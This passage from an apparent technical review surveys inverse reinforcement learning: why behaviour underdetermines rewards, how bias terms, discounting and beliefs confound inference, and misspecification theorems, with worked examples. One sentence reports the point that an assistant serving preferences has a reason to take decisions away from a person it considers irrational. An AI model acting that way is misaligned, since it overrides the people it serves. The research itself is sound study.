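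1. A program can produce the policy from any pair that fits, by running the planner on the reward function. The shortest program for the policy is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest program for any such pair.
2. A few lines of code turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. For the fully rational one, the code assigns a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and adds a planner that loops over the actions and picks the highest reward.
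3. Each degenerate pair is therefore within a small, fixed number of bits of the simplest pair that fits, whatever that pair is.
4. It also takes little code to reverse the sign of a reward function and have the planner reverse it back. For any pair that fits, including the true one, another pair with exactly the opposite reward function fits too and is about as simple.

The argument holds only for programming languages in which these operations are short. In a contrived language, the true pair could have the shortest program.

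This shows only that degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as the simplest pair. For simplicity to favour them over the true pair, the true pair must be clearly more complex. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is, but they call this a conjecture. One of their examples is anchoring, in which irrelevant numbers influence people's judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable account of these people's wants would have to specify how strong the effect is for each person, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would need similar details for every other bias, whereas the degenerate pairs contain none. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, both between cultures and within them, and some change their minds when they hear an argument. Finally, thinkers have spent thousands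 of years looking for a simple rule that separates wants from errors, without success.

This is the weakest part of the case. The true pair may be very complex and still be the simplest explanation, because human behaviour is complex too. If a biased planner turns goals into behaviour, the shortest program for the policy might contain both the planner and the goals. The degenerate pairs, which add code to that program, would then be slightly longer. Even a slight difference could matter a lot, because if prior probability halves with each extra bit, a gap of ten bits means odds of about 1,000 to 1. But gaps that small depend on the choice of programming language, and the observer cannot determine which language to use from the person's behaviour.

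Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not rule out the indifferent planner, which runs as fast as the policy. Penalising only complex reward functions favours the indifferent pair, whose reward function is zero everywhere, and penalising only complex planners favours the other two degenerate pairs. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes all three, but not a mixture that uses one degenerate pair in some situations and another in the rest.

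This sort of ambiguity is often harmless in science. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares general relativity with a rival theory that makes identical predictions. No observation could change the relative probability of the two, but this makes no practical difference because both predict equally well. Ambiguity about preferences makes a large practical difference, because an assistant that believes she wants dessert will act differently from one that believes she wants to be rid of it.

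### Assumptions that narrow the choice

Unlike any practical method, the theorem allows every conceivable planner. It gives no reason to prefer either a Boltzmann-rational model or a structured one. Both models depend on what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They infer that people share such assumptions because people often agree about what others want.

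They give the example of Alice, who has a strong hand at poker and calls rather than folds against Bob, who has been betting confidently. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two reward functions are exact opposites, but calling is rational under each, given the matching belief. Knowing that she calculated the odds from the cards alone could show which reward function she has, but an observer would first need to know which processes in her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob. In practice, an observer would watch what she does when she knows Bob's hand, but interpreting that also requires assumptions about her.

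The choice of assumptions matters more when the assistant can influence the person. Suppose a manipulative advertisement leads someone to buy a product. An assistant that assumes she is rational concludes that she wanted it, and may show her more such advertisements. Modelling her errors would avoid this, but Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that an assistant serving her preferences has a reason to take decisions away from her if it considers her irrational.

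Later methods state the assumptions they add. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) relies on tasks with known rewards, as one version of Shah and colleagues' method did. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) assumes that a person pursues the same reward however far ahead she looks, and that she explicitly adds up rewards over only a limited number of steps. Both assumptions draw on experiments in which models of this kind explained people's choices better than the alternatives did. They rule out the anti-rational and indifferent planners, because every planner they allow pursues the reward as far ahead as it looks.

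### One unknown bias

Ambiguity remains even when the observer knows almost everything about the planner. Suppose a man picks dessert over fruit 73 per cent of the time. The observer correctly assumes that he is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, except that dessert may tempt him beyond what he thinks it is worth. The log-odds of his choice, the logarithm of 0.73/0.27, are 1, so

preference + temptation = 1

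Here the preference is how much more he values dessert than fruit, so it is negative if he values fruit more. His choices would be exactly the same whether his preference was 1 with no temptation or −1 with a temptation of 2.

A structured human model needs priors to divide the total between the preference and the temptation. Suppose the observer gives both normal priors centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1 for the preference and 2 for the temptation. Bayes' rule then divides the total in proportion to the variances, 1 and 4. If the total is 1, the estimates settle at 0.2 for the preference and 0.8 for the temptation with unlimited data. An observer who leaves out the bias term estimates the preference as 1.

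| Truth | Estimate without bias term | Error | Estimate with bias term | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dessert worth 1 more, no temptation | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Dessert worth 1 less, temptation of 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

The first row shows absorption. He simply likes dessert, but the bias term takes up four-fifths of his liking, and the observer counts that share as weakness. In the second row, the bias term reduces the error but doesn't remove it, and both observers still conclude that he prefers dessert.

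If these were the only two possibilities, the structured model would have the smaller expected squared error whenever the second had more than a 20 per cent chance of being true. For the structured model to have the smaller expected absolute error, that chance would have to be more than 50 per cent.

Across many people, whether modelling temptation helps depends on how well the prior matches the temptations they feel. Suppose preferences vary with a standard deviation of 1, as the model assumes, while temptations vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of only 0.5. Ignoring temptation gives a mean squared error of 0.25. The structured model above, whose prior for temptation has a standard deviation of 2, gives 0.65, but the same model with a prior standard deviation of 0.5 gives 0.20. The wider prior does worse than ignoring temptation whenever the true standard deviation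 of temptation is below about 0.82. A prior of the right width never does worse than ignoring temptation, but an observer cannot learn the right width from choices between dessert and fruit.

The structured model does have the advantage of leaving some uncertainty. With unlimited data, the observer without a bias term becomes certain that he prefers dessert, while the observer with a bias term levels off at a probability of 59 per cent. An assistant that uncertain has a reason to ask him before throwing away the fruit.

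In the canteen, the observer could separate the two influences because some fresh dishes were far from the till. Here, every dessert comes with the temptation, so the correlation is 1 and no number of measurements can separate the temptation from the preference.

### The size of rewards and β

Now suppose there is no temptation and the observer knows everything about the planner except β. As in the lunch example, choices reveal only the product of β and the gap in value. Raters' attention can create a similar problem in the data used to train language models. A rater who cares a lot about accuracy but seldom checks it may make much the same choices as one who cares a little and always checks.

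Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, show how to remove the ambiguity in a game between two opponents, each of whom is Boltzmann-rational given how the other plays. They write rewards as a weighted sum of known features and fix the norm of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares). They prove that the weights and β are then identifiable if and only if the features vary enough for each weight to have a distinct effect on play and the players do not choose completely at random.

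Fixing one number is enough because the data leave only one undetermined. Suppose the data show that β times the first weight is 3 and β times the second is 4, which makes a list of length 5. If the observer assumes the true weights have length 1, the inferred weights are 0.6 and 0.8 and β is 5. If the observer assumes a length of 10, the weights are 6 and 8 and β is 0.5. The second feature matters a third more than the first in either case, so a wrong guess about the length doesn't change the ratio. Virk and colleagues confirmed this in simulations where the assumed length ranged from a tenth of the true length to ten times it.

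For one person with one β, the length is only a unit of measurement, but it becomes a substantive assumption when the observer compares people. Suppose Ana chooses soup over a sandwich 95 per cent of the time and Ben chooses the sandwich 73 per cent of the time, which are log-odds of 3 and 1. If both have β = 1, Ana cares three times as much as Ben, and an assistant ordering one lunch for the two of them should choose soup. If Ana's β is 6 and Ben's is still 1, the difference in value between the two lunches is 0.5 for Ana and 1 for Ben, so the assistant should choose the sandwich.

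A structured model that lets β differ between situations brings back the same problem within a single person. If Ana chooses lunch consistently but pensions erratically, she may care less about pensions or find them harder to judge. Fixing the scale of her rewards once doesn't show which explanation is right, because each additional β adds an unknown. The observer would need a choice that appears in both situations and matters equally to her in each.

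### When rewards arrive later

When people choose with the future in mind, their behaviour does not identify their rewards, even if we know their planner completely. Suppose a pupil can revise or rest on the evening before a test. Revising bores him, which gives him a reward of −0.8. If he revises he will pass, which is worth 2 to him, and if he rests he will fail, which is worth 0. His discount factor γ is 0.9 per day, so revising has a value of −0.8 + 0.9 × 2 = 1 and resting has a value of 0. With β = 1, he revises 73 per cent of the time.

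Rawat and Rust describe an estimate of the reward that is always available:

estimated reward = log π(action | state)

Here π(action | state) is the probability that the person takes the action in that state. For the pupil, the estimated reward is log 0.73 = −0.31 for revising and log 0.27 = −1.31 for resting. On the day of the test he has no choice, so the probability is 1 and the estimated reward is log 1 = 0 whether he passes or fails. The gap between revising and resting is still 1, so the estimate predicts his behaviour perfectly. But it describes a pupil who prefers revising for its own sake and does not care whether he passes.

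The estimate goes wrong because the probability of an action reflects everything the person expects to follow from it. With β = 1,

log π(action | state) = reward + γ × expected value of the next state − value of the present state

The estimate counts all of this as immediate reward. It is one member of a large family. For any function h that assigns a number to each state, the reward function

reward + γ × expected h(next state) − h(present state)

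produces the same behaviour as the original. The term −h(present state) is the same for every action, so it cannot influence the choice. The term γ × h(next state) cancels the charge that will fall due in the next state, so the change makes no route more attractive than another. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, sets out the corresponding theorem, which the economists Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002. If the observer knows the discount factor and the transition probabilities, two reward functions give the same choice probabilities only if they differ in this way.

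Modern neural methods can end up with the same estimate. In adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a classifier learns to distinguish a person's moves from those of a program that imitates her, and the program learns to produce moves that the classifier can't tell from hers. Kang shows that if training succeeds completely and the result of each action is certain, the classifier's score is log π(action | state), which the observer could have obtained by counting choices. The method is then designed to split the score into a reward and a function h. The split is unique only under further conditions, including that rewards depend only on the state. The pupil's boredom breaks this condition because it depends on an action, revising.

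### What economists assume instead

Counting unknowns shows how much the observer has to assume. Suppose someone faces ten situations with three possible actions in each. Her choice probabilities contain 20 free numbers, because the three in each situation must add up to one. Her reward function contains 30 unknowns, her discount factor adds one, and her beliefs about where each action leads add 270.

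Economists usually fill the gap of ten by taking the reward of one action in each state as known, and they call this the anchor action. In Rust's study of when to replace bus engines, the anchor was replacement, whose cost was part of the model. The difference in value between another action and the anchor is the logarithm of how often the person takes that action relative to the anchor. Because the anchor's reward is known, the probabilities of taking it determine the value of each state, through an equation with only one solution. Each action's reward is then its value minus the discounted value of what comes next.

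Kang calls the anchor a normalisation that doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", because a model with the wrong anchor still fits perfectly but gives wrong rewards. Both claims hold in the pupil example. If the observer sets the rewards for resting, failing and passing at 0, 0 and 2, the reward for revising comes out correctly at −0.8. If the observer sets all three at 0, the fit is just as good, but the reward for revising comes out at +1. The observer therefore needs outside knowledge to choose the right anchor. Rawat and Rust give an example of a plausible anchor from a study of serialised fiction, which set the reward at 0 from the point where a reader stops reading.

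Anchors also require the observer to know the person's discount factor and beliefs. Suppose the observer correctly values passing at 2, and failing and resting at 0. The pupil's 73 per cent then fits any of these descriptions:

| Discount factor | Believed chance of passing after revising | Inferred reward for revising |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100% | −0.8 |
| 0.4 | 100% | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 50% | +0.1 |

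The same revision habits could come from a patient pupil who dislikes revising, an impatient one who quite enjoys it, or a patient one who enjoys it a little but doubts that it works. Rust showed in 1994 that behaviour alone cannot generally separate rewards, discounting and beliefs. This matters for structured human models because short-sightedness and false beliefs are two of the most common bias terms. A researcher who adds them and estimates everything from the same choices adds unknowns to a problem that already had too many to identify from behaviour.

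Economists often assume a value for the discount factor and rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. The second assumption makes the 270 unknown beliefs measurable, since the observer can record what follows each action. It also rules out the planning fallacy by definition. Rawat and Rust mention ways to relax these assumptions, each of which needs some other restriction. Choices can reveal the discount factor if beliefs are accurate and the rewards meet certain conditions, and they can reveal beliefs if the reward is known. For example, an observer can safely assume that professional tennis players want to win the game they are serving.

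Watching the same person in different environments can also help. If the school cancels the test, the pupil revises 31 per cent of the time, which is log-odds of −0.8 and reveals his boredom directly. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that two sufficiently different environments can be enough. Their method chooses the environments that reveal most about the reward, and in their experiments needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives. But the guarantee assumes a Boltzmann-rational expert with a known β. If the pupil is also more prone to distraction when there is no test, the observer will mistake some of his distraction for boredom.

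### Predictions that survive

An observer who cannot identify the reward can still make some predictions safely. For the pupil, the true rewards and the estimate log π(action | state) lead to the following chances that he revises:

| Change | With the true rewards | With the estimated rewards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 73% |
| A bonus worth 0.5 for revising | 82% | 82% |
| Passing becomes worth twice as much | 94% | 73% |
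| The school cancels the test | 31% | 73% |

The bonus adds the same known amount to both reward functions, so they still differ only by a function h and still predict the same behaviour. This holds for any known addition to the rewards, as long as the discount factor and the consequences of each action stay the same. Doubling the value of passing is different because the size of the change depends on a reward the observer has got wrong. Cancelling the test changes where the actions lead, so the contributions of h no longer cancel out. Rawat and Rust cite work showing that important classes of predictions still hold in this way, though others depend heavily on the assumptions used to identify the reward.

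The man who picks dessert 73 per cent of the time is a similar case. If the price of dessert rises by an amount worth 0.5 to him, he will pick it 62 per cent of the time, whether he likes dessert or only finds it tempting. When he orders the day before, with nothing to tempt him, he will pick it 73 per cent of the time if he likes dessert and 27 per cent of the time if he only finds it tempting.

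## Proofs about how far a wrong human model misleads

In most of the examples so far, the observer knew the planner exactly except for one or two numbers. Real models of humans are also wrong in ways their builders don't know about. If a nearly correct model guaranteed a nearly correct reward, researchers could refine their models bit by bit and expect their inferences to improve. Two groups have tried to prove how far this guarantee holds, and their results look contradictory at first.

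### Model error and reward error

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) assume that the observer knows the form of the reward function but not some of the numbers in it, such as the spot where a pilot is trying to land. The observer assumes a human model and picks the numbers that make the observed actions most probable under that model. The reward error is the squared distance between these numbers and the true ones. They do not measure how well an assistant would perform with the inferred reward, because some environments magnify even a small mistake.

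The proofs measure model error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the person's actual behaviour to the model's predictions. The worst-case error is the largest divergence over all situations and all possible rewards. The average error uses only the person's true reward and weights the divergence in each situation by how often she gets into it.

Suppose a customer prefers soup to a sandwich by one point. With β = 1, the Boltzmann-rational model predicts that she takes soup 73 per cent of the time. In fact, sandwiches by the till tempt her by half a point, so she takes soup only 62 per cent of the time. The divergence is

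0.62 × log(0.62/0.73) + 0.38 × log(0.38/0.27) ≈ 0.028

An observer who ignores the till infers a preference of 0.5 instead of 1, which is a squared error of 0.25.

### A tiny model error that ruins the inference

Hong and colleagues' Theorem 2 applies to any task with continuous actions, any assumed human model and any set of observed actions. However small a divergence from the model we allow, there is a possible person who stays within it, even in the worst case, and whose reward the observer still gets badly wrong. The observed actions are this person's most likely ones, so the error does not come from an unlucky sample.

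In an example adapted from their appendix, someone sets a dial between 0 and 1. Her taste is also a number between 0 and 1, and people with a higher number like higher settings. The observer sees her choose 0.99 and infers a taste close to 1. But suppose that only people with a taste below 0.001 are a billion times more likely than the model predicts to stop in a tiny interval around 0.99. If the interval is 10⁻¹³ wide, they still land in it only about six times in 100,000, and the divergence is about 0.001. Yet an observer who knew of this quirk would conclude from the same choice that her taste was almost certainly below 0.001.

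(As printed, the theorem puts the squared error above half the largest squared distance between any two rewards. That is not always possible. If the inferred taste is 0.5, the true one can be at most 0.5 away, which gives a quarter. The construction does guarantee a quarter, which is bad enough.)

The quirk has to sit exactly where the observer happened to look and affect only people with the true reward. Hong and colleagues call this construction adversarial and think it unlikely to occur in practice, which seems right. But the theorem does prove that a small divergence does not by itself guarantee a good inference.

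### A ceiling on the reward error

With two further assumptions, Hong and colleagues obtain a guarantee, Theorem 3:

expected squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

The first assumption is that a single reward fits the data best under the true human model, and that this is the person's true reward. The second is strong log-concavity, which means that if we plot the log-probability of an action against the unknown reward number, the curve bends downwards everywhere with a curvature of at least c. This rules out an action that becomes less likely as the number rises and then more likely again. Hong and colleagues give a small grid world that violates this assumption, where moving up is the best action when the reward number is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6.

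The last step of their printed proof treats one term as a divergence although its actions come from a different distribution. With unlimited data, a shorter argument gives the same bound:

1. The observer's fit settles on the reward with the smallest divergence from real behaviour.
2. The true reward has some divergence d under the assumed model. The best fit cannot have a divergence below zero, so the true reward fits worse by at most d.
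3. Because of the curvature, a reward at distance x from the best fit must fit worse by at least (c/2)x².
4. So (c/2)x² is at most d, and x² is at most 2d/c.

In the soup example, if preferences can range from −2 to 2 points, c is about 0.07 and the squared error can be at most 0.80. The actual squared error is 0.25.

Two corollaries apply this to common biases. Let A be the number of actions and R the largest possible reward. If the person discounts with γ₁ and the model assumes γ₂, then

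average divergence ≤ 2AR × |γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂))

If the person has false beliefs about where actions lead, then

average divergence ≤ 2AR × (largest error in the transition probabilities) / (1 − γ)²

where the error for an action is the sum of the differences over all possible next states. In both cases, the ceiling on the reward error falls to zero as the model error does. But it can be very high. With five actions, rewards of up to 3, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the first formula allows a divergence of 500. The customer whose behaviour was 11 percentage points off the prediction had a divergence of 0.028.

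### Grid worlds and a lunar lander

Hong and colleagues also ran experiments to measure these errors in practice. In three grid worlds, a simulated person could head for a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer point worth 1, and each move had a 30 per cent chance of going astray. The observer knew everything except the value of the goal. Some of the simulated people underestimated how often moves went astray, and others were too short-sighted. As these biases grew, the model error and the reward error rose together, and small model errors did not produce large reward errors. The pattern was the same in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer had to infer where the pad was from simulated pilots who misjudged their thrusters or had not finished learning the game.

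Hong and colleagues then collected games from ten people and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The observer's model mixed a near-optimal pilot with this imitation. The inferred position of the pad became more accurate as the share of the imitation rose.

This is encouraging, but it is an easy test of what happens when researchers add structure. Mixing in the imitation moves the model straight towards the truth and reduces all of its errors together, whereas a researcher who adds a term for gravity corrects only one error. The observer also had only one number to infer, and no bias terms that could absorb part of it.

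### Whether a better model always infers better

Refining the human model lowers Theorem 3's upper bound on the error in the inferred reward, but the error may have been far below the old bound and can rise towards the new one. The theorem therefore doesn't support Hong and colleagues' conclusion that, under their assumptions, refining the model will steadily improve the inferred reward.

The canteen with two biases is a counterexample. Nearness to the till added 0.5 to the customer's choice strength, unfamiliar names subtracted 0.5, and their effects on the estimate of w, the weight she puts on freshness, cancelled out. With unlimited data and a noise variance of 1, the figures are:

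| Human model | Average divergence | Ceiling on squared error | Actual squared error in w |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bias terms | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Nearness, strength known | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Nearness, strength fitted | 0.125 | 0.625 | 0.22 |
| Both biases, strengths known | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(These ceilings use the curvature averaged over dishes, which is all the four-step argument needs. In the third row, the ceiling covers the errors in w and the fitted strength together.)

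Adding the correct pull of the till halves the divergence and the ceiling, but it makes a previously perfect estimate of w worse. If the observer has to fit the strength of the pull, even the ceiling rises, because freshness and nearness are correlated. The data therefore distinguish poorly between them, and c falls from 1 to 0.4. For the man choosing between dessert and fruit, every dessert comes with the temptation, so c would be zero and there would be no ceiling. The assumption of a unique best fit excludes his case. Hong and colleagues explicitly set identifiability aside as a separate question, but it is often the main question for anyone adding bias terms.

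The assumption also removes sampling error, because it makes the true reward the best fit to the data the observer has. With a correct model, the upper bound is therefore zero even for a few observations. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a bound that accounts for sample size. It is the sum of a misspecification term and a term that grows with the complexity of the model family and shrinks as observations accumulate. A more detailed model would usually lower the first term and raise the second. But this bound limits the gap between fitted and real behaviour, and does not limit the error in the inferred reward.

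Theorem 3 does support the more limited conclusion that if a model's divergence is small compared with c, the inferred reward must be close to the true one, whatever the remaining errors are. For example, a divergence below 0.05 × c guarantees a squared error below 0.1. The theorem uses the divergence at the true reward, so researchers need a task with a known reward to measure it. Fitting choices well when the reward is unknown does not show that this divergence is small, and a model that predicts choices better can still infer the reward less accurately.

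### Errors that do no harm

Skalse and Abate ask which errors in a human model still allow an observer to infer the right reward function. Suppose the observer assumes one model while the person behaves according to another. Skalse and Abate call the assumed model robust to this misspecification if it meets three conditions. It must be able to explain whatever the person does, every reward function that fits the behaviour under it must be equivalent to the person's true one, and it must lead to an equivalent reward function when it is correct. Two reward functions are equivalent under their looser standard if the same behaviour is optimal for both, and under their stricter standard if both rank all possible policies in the same order.

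The results cover the Boltzmann-rational model, the maximum-causal-entropy model, and the optimal model, in which people never make mistakes. In the maximum-causal-entropy model, a person maximises reward plus a bonus for behaving randomly, weighted by α.

| Assumed model | Errors it tolerates if only the best behaviour matters | Errors it tolerates if the whole ranking matters |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
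| Boltzmann-rational | Any that leave the best action the most likely one in every situation | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but with no simple description | A wrong α |

An observer who uses the optimal model assumes that whatever the person does is best, so every mistake distorts the inferred reward. The Boltzmann-rational model allows for mistakes, so they usually do much less damage. Suppose soup is worth 2 to a customer, a sandwich 1 and a salad 0, but because the salads are by the till, she takes soup 50 per cent of the time, salad 40 per cent and a sandwich 10 per cent. With β = 1, the observer correctly infers that she likes soup best, but wrongly infers that salad is only 0.2 points behind instead of 2. An assistant relying on this inference would correctly order her soup, but if the soup ran out, it would order salad when she would prefer a sandwich.

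A structured human model therefore needs no term for a bias that is too weak to change a person's most frequent choice, if the observer only wants to know what is best for that person in the same situation. Adding one can even lead the observer to the wrong answer. If the man who picks dessert simply likes it more than fruit, an observer whose model assumes a temptation of 2 will wrongly conclude that he prefers fruit.

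A wrong β is harmless as long as β is the same in every situation the person faces, because the error then only rescales the rewards. β can even depend on what she wants.

The Boltzmann-rational and maximum-causal-entropy models are similar, but an observer who assumes one when a person follows the other can misjudge what that person values. Suppose one canteen serves a single dish worth 1 and another serves ten dishes worth 0.5 each. With β = 1, a Boltzmann-rational person goes to the first canteen 62 per cent of the time. With α = 1, a maximum-causal-entropy person goes to the second 86 per cent of the time, because the larger menu gives them more ways to behave randomly. An observer who assumed this person was Boltzmann-rational would conclude that the ten dishes were better.

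Schwarzer and colleagues summarise these results by saying that assuming an incorrect model almost always produces an incorrect reward. This summary is fair under the stricter standard, but it omits how robust the Boltzmann-rational model is under the looser one.

### When nearly right counts

Under either standard, two reward functions are either equivalent or not, so a slightly wrong answer counts the same as a disastrous one. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate instead measure how far apart the two reward functions are. They remove the parts of each function that cannot affect the ranking of policies, rescale what is left to length 1, and take half the distance between the results. A value of 0 means the two reward functions rank policies the same way, 1 means they rank them in the opposite order, and 0.5 means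 the reward functions are roughly unrelated.

Skalse and Abate chose this measure, which they and four colleagues had introduced in 2023, because the squared distance that Hong and colleagues use can be misleading. Doubling every reward doesn't change what a person wants, but it can produce a large squared distance. A slight preference for soup and a slight preference for sandwiches are very close in squared distance, even though they are opposites. They also object that real data seldom have a unique best fit, and that Hong and colleagues leave open whether strong log-concavity typically holds.

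The new distance makes it possible to state exactly which errors the Boltzmann-rational and maximum-causal-entropy models tolerate. An error is tolerable if the person behaves exactly as the model predicts for someone who wants nearly the same things. Villin and colleagues make a similar assumption in their method for choosing informative environments. They prove that if a reward close to the true one explains the expert's behaviour, the learned reward transfers to new environments as well as the expert does, apart from the usual estimation error. This guarantee is modest for someone who gives in to temptation, because an assistant that does as well as he does may give in too.

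Skalse and Abate also prove that no continuous human model is robust to arbitrarily small changes in behaviour. With β = 1, a customer who prefers soup by 0.01 takes it 50.25 per cent of the time, and one who prefers sandwiches by 0.01 takes soup 49.75 per cent of the time, so their behaviour differs by only half a percentage point even though their preferences are opposite. Requiring rewards to have a minimum size does not help, because a reward function can be large and still consist almost entirely of parts that do not affect the ranking. But the result is less alarming than it sounds, because it counts a mistake about a very weak preference as a complete reversal, even though the person would hardly notice if an assistant made that mistake.

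### Discounting and beliefs

Skalse and Abate prove that if the discount factor or the transition probabilities are wrong by any amount, the optimal, Boltzmann-rational and maximum-causal-entropy models cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5.

For the discount factor, suppose Ben and Cleo can walk straight home or go past a viewpoint. Ben gains 90 on reaching the viewpoint and loses 100 on leaving it, while Cleo loses 90 and then gains 100. Both discount by 0.9 per step, so the 100 is worth 90 when they decide. The two amounts cancel, and Ben and Cleo behave identically. With a discount factor of 0.89, the detour would be worth +1 to Ben and −1 to Cleo. An observer who assumes 0.89 sees the same behaviour from both and must give the same answer for both. But under that assumption they want opposite things, so the answer must be at least 0.5 away from one of them. Assuming 0.899 would shrink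 the values to +0.1 and −0.1, but they would still be opposites.

To see how wrong transition probabilities can mislead an observer, imagine a walker on ice. When she steps to the right, she lands straight to the right or on either of the two diagonals, with equal probability. One possible reward function gives her 3 for landing straight to the right and 0 for either diagonal. Another gives her −3 for landing straight to the right and 3 for either diagonal. On ice, a step to the right is worth 1 on average under both, so the observer cannot tell from her behaviour which one she has. If the observer thinks the ground is dry, so that she always lands straight to the right, the step is worth 3 under the first reward function and −3 under the second.

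The proofs apply to almost any model in which people discount by a constant factor and care about expected rewards, so adding terms for other biases does not remove the problem. Even with a correct model, the inferred reward may not carry over to new conditions. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Skalse and Abate show that if the discount factor or the transition probabilities change at all, reward functions that fitted the original behaviour equally well can be as far apart as the measure allows.

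A researcher who correctly models hyperbolic discounting, instead of assuming a constant discount factor, removes one error but may lose identifiability. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), Skalse and Abate find that when agents use hyperbolic or other non-constant discounting, their behaviour generally does not contain enough information to identify even the optimal policy.

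### Why the two sets of proofs agree

Hong and colleagues' corollary limits the damage that a small error in the discount factor can do, whereas Skalse and Abate's theorem shows that it can do almost any amount. Both results are correct because they allow different reward functions. Ben and Cleo's rewards contain large amounts that almost cancel, and a small error in discounting leaves a remainder that outweighs everything else. Hong and colleagues exclude such pairs by limiting the size of rewards and assuming that the data single out one answer.

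Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their negative results may not hold if the observer can rule out some reward functions in advance. In the example of the pupil who revises for a test, doing so keeps the errors small. Suppose the observer knows that passing is worth 2 to the pupil and that resting and failing are worth 0. Assuming a discount factor of 0.89 instead of 0.9 then changes the inferred reward for revising only from −0.80 to −0.78. If the observer thinks the pupil expects revision to work 95 per cent of the time, when the pupil is in fact certain of it, the inferred reward changes from −0.80 to −0.71. But the observer's assumptions about the rewards have to be true, and the observer cannot check them from the pupil's behaviour.

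Even with such knowledge, small errors about time and beliefs grow when rewards are far off. Suppose a gardener decides whether to spend the evening planting bulbs, and does so 73 per cent of the time. The flowers will be worth 10 to her in 100 days, and the observer knows this. Her β is 1, her discount factor is 0.99 a day, and she is sure the bulbs will survive. The flowers are then worth 3.66 to her now, so the planting itself must be worth −2.66. The observer gets one thing slightly wrong:

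| Mistake in the human model | Inferred reward for planting |
|---|---|
| None | −2.66 |
| β is 1.01 instead of 1 | −2.67 |
| An imaginary temptation of 0.01 to go outside | −2.67 |
| Discount factor is 0.98 instead of 0.99 | −0.33 |
| She expects a 1% chance each day of losing the bulbs | −0.34 |

The wrong β and the imaginary temptation affect the decision once, so they barely change the answer. The errors in discounting and beliefs compound over 100 days, so a chore the gardener finds tedious looks like one she hardly minds. Small errors in these parts of a structured model are therefore the most dangerous. A Boltzmann-rational model of the gardener also needs a discount factor and an assumption about what she expects, so leaving out the bias terms does not avoid the danger. Published estimates of how people discount the future vary considerably, as Skalse and Abate point out, so an error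 of one per cent a day would be easy to make.

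## Simulations in which the true reward is known

The proofs show what can go wrong with an inaccurate human model, but not how much harm it usually does, which simulations can measure. The experimenter writes a program that stands in for a person, gives it a reward function and a bias, and compares its true reward with the one an observer infers from its behaviour. As Chan, Critch and Dragan point out in *Human irrationality*, experimenters can't do this with real people. They can't choose people's biases, and any estimate of someone's true preferences already depends on assumptions about that person's errors.

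### One bias at a time

Chan and colleagues make the strongest case for structured models. They start from the Bellman update, a formula for how much each state is worth to a perfect planner:

value of a state = the highest, over all actions, of the expected (reward + γ × value of the next state)

Applying the formula to every state repeatedly, until the values stop changing, gives the best plan. Each simulated bias alters one part of the formula:

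| Bias | Alteration |
|---|---|
| Random error | Replace the highest value with an average that favours better actions, as in the Boltzmann-rational model |
| Short-sightedness | Lower γ, or apply the formula only a few times |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Divide by 1 + k × value of the next state |
| Illusion of control | Raise each transition probability to the power n, then rescale |
| Optimism or pessimism | Inflate the probability of good outcomes, or of bad ones |
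| Loss aversion | Compress large rewards and weight losses differently from gains |
| Attention to peaks | Count the most intense reward instead of the total |

For example, if someone has an 80 per cent chance of ending up where she intends and a 20 per cent chance of ending up in one other place, then with n = 2 she plans as if her chance of ending up where she intends were 94 per cent.

The simulated people moved around 20 randomly generated worlds, each with ten states and two actions. Three of the states each carried a reward of one of four sizes, giving 64 possible reward functions. An observer watched up to 30 moves at a time and applied Bayes' rule exactly. The score was the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the observer gives to the true reward function. It is 0 for an observer who is certain and right, and log 64 = 4.16 for one who still considers all 64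 equally likely.

Observers who knew the bias often learned more from a biased person than from a perfect planner. This happened at one or more strengths of every bias except loss aversion. A perfect planner who prefers soup takes it every day, however slight the preference, whereas a Boltzmann-rational person takes it more often the more she prefers it. Short-sightedness had a similar effect in a driving simulation. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead all merged between two other cars, however much they cared about speed. Among drivers who planned three steps ahead, those who cared most about speed left the road to overtake, so the observer could tell them from the others.

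The observer benefits from this only if it models the bias correctly. When it treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10, it did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept the prior. The same can happen with the customer who prefers soup but picks up sandwiches by the till. After 100 lunches, the observer gave odds of e⁵⁰ to 1 against her true preference, which is a log loss of 50. If it had ignored the lunches, its log loss would have been 0.69.

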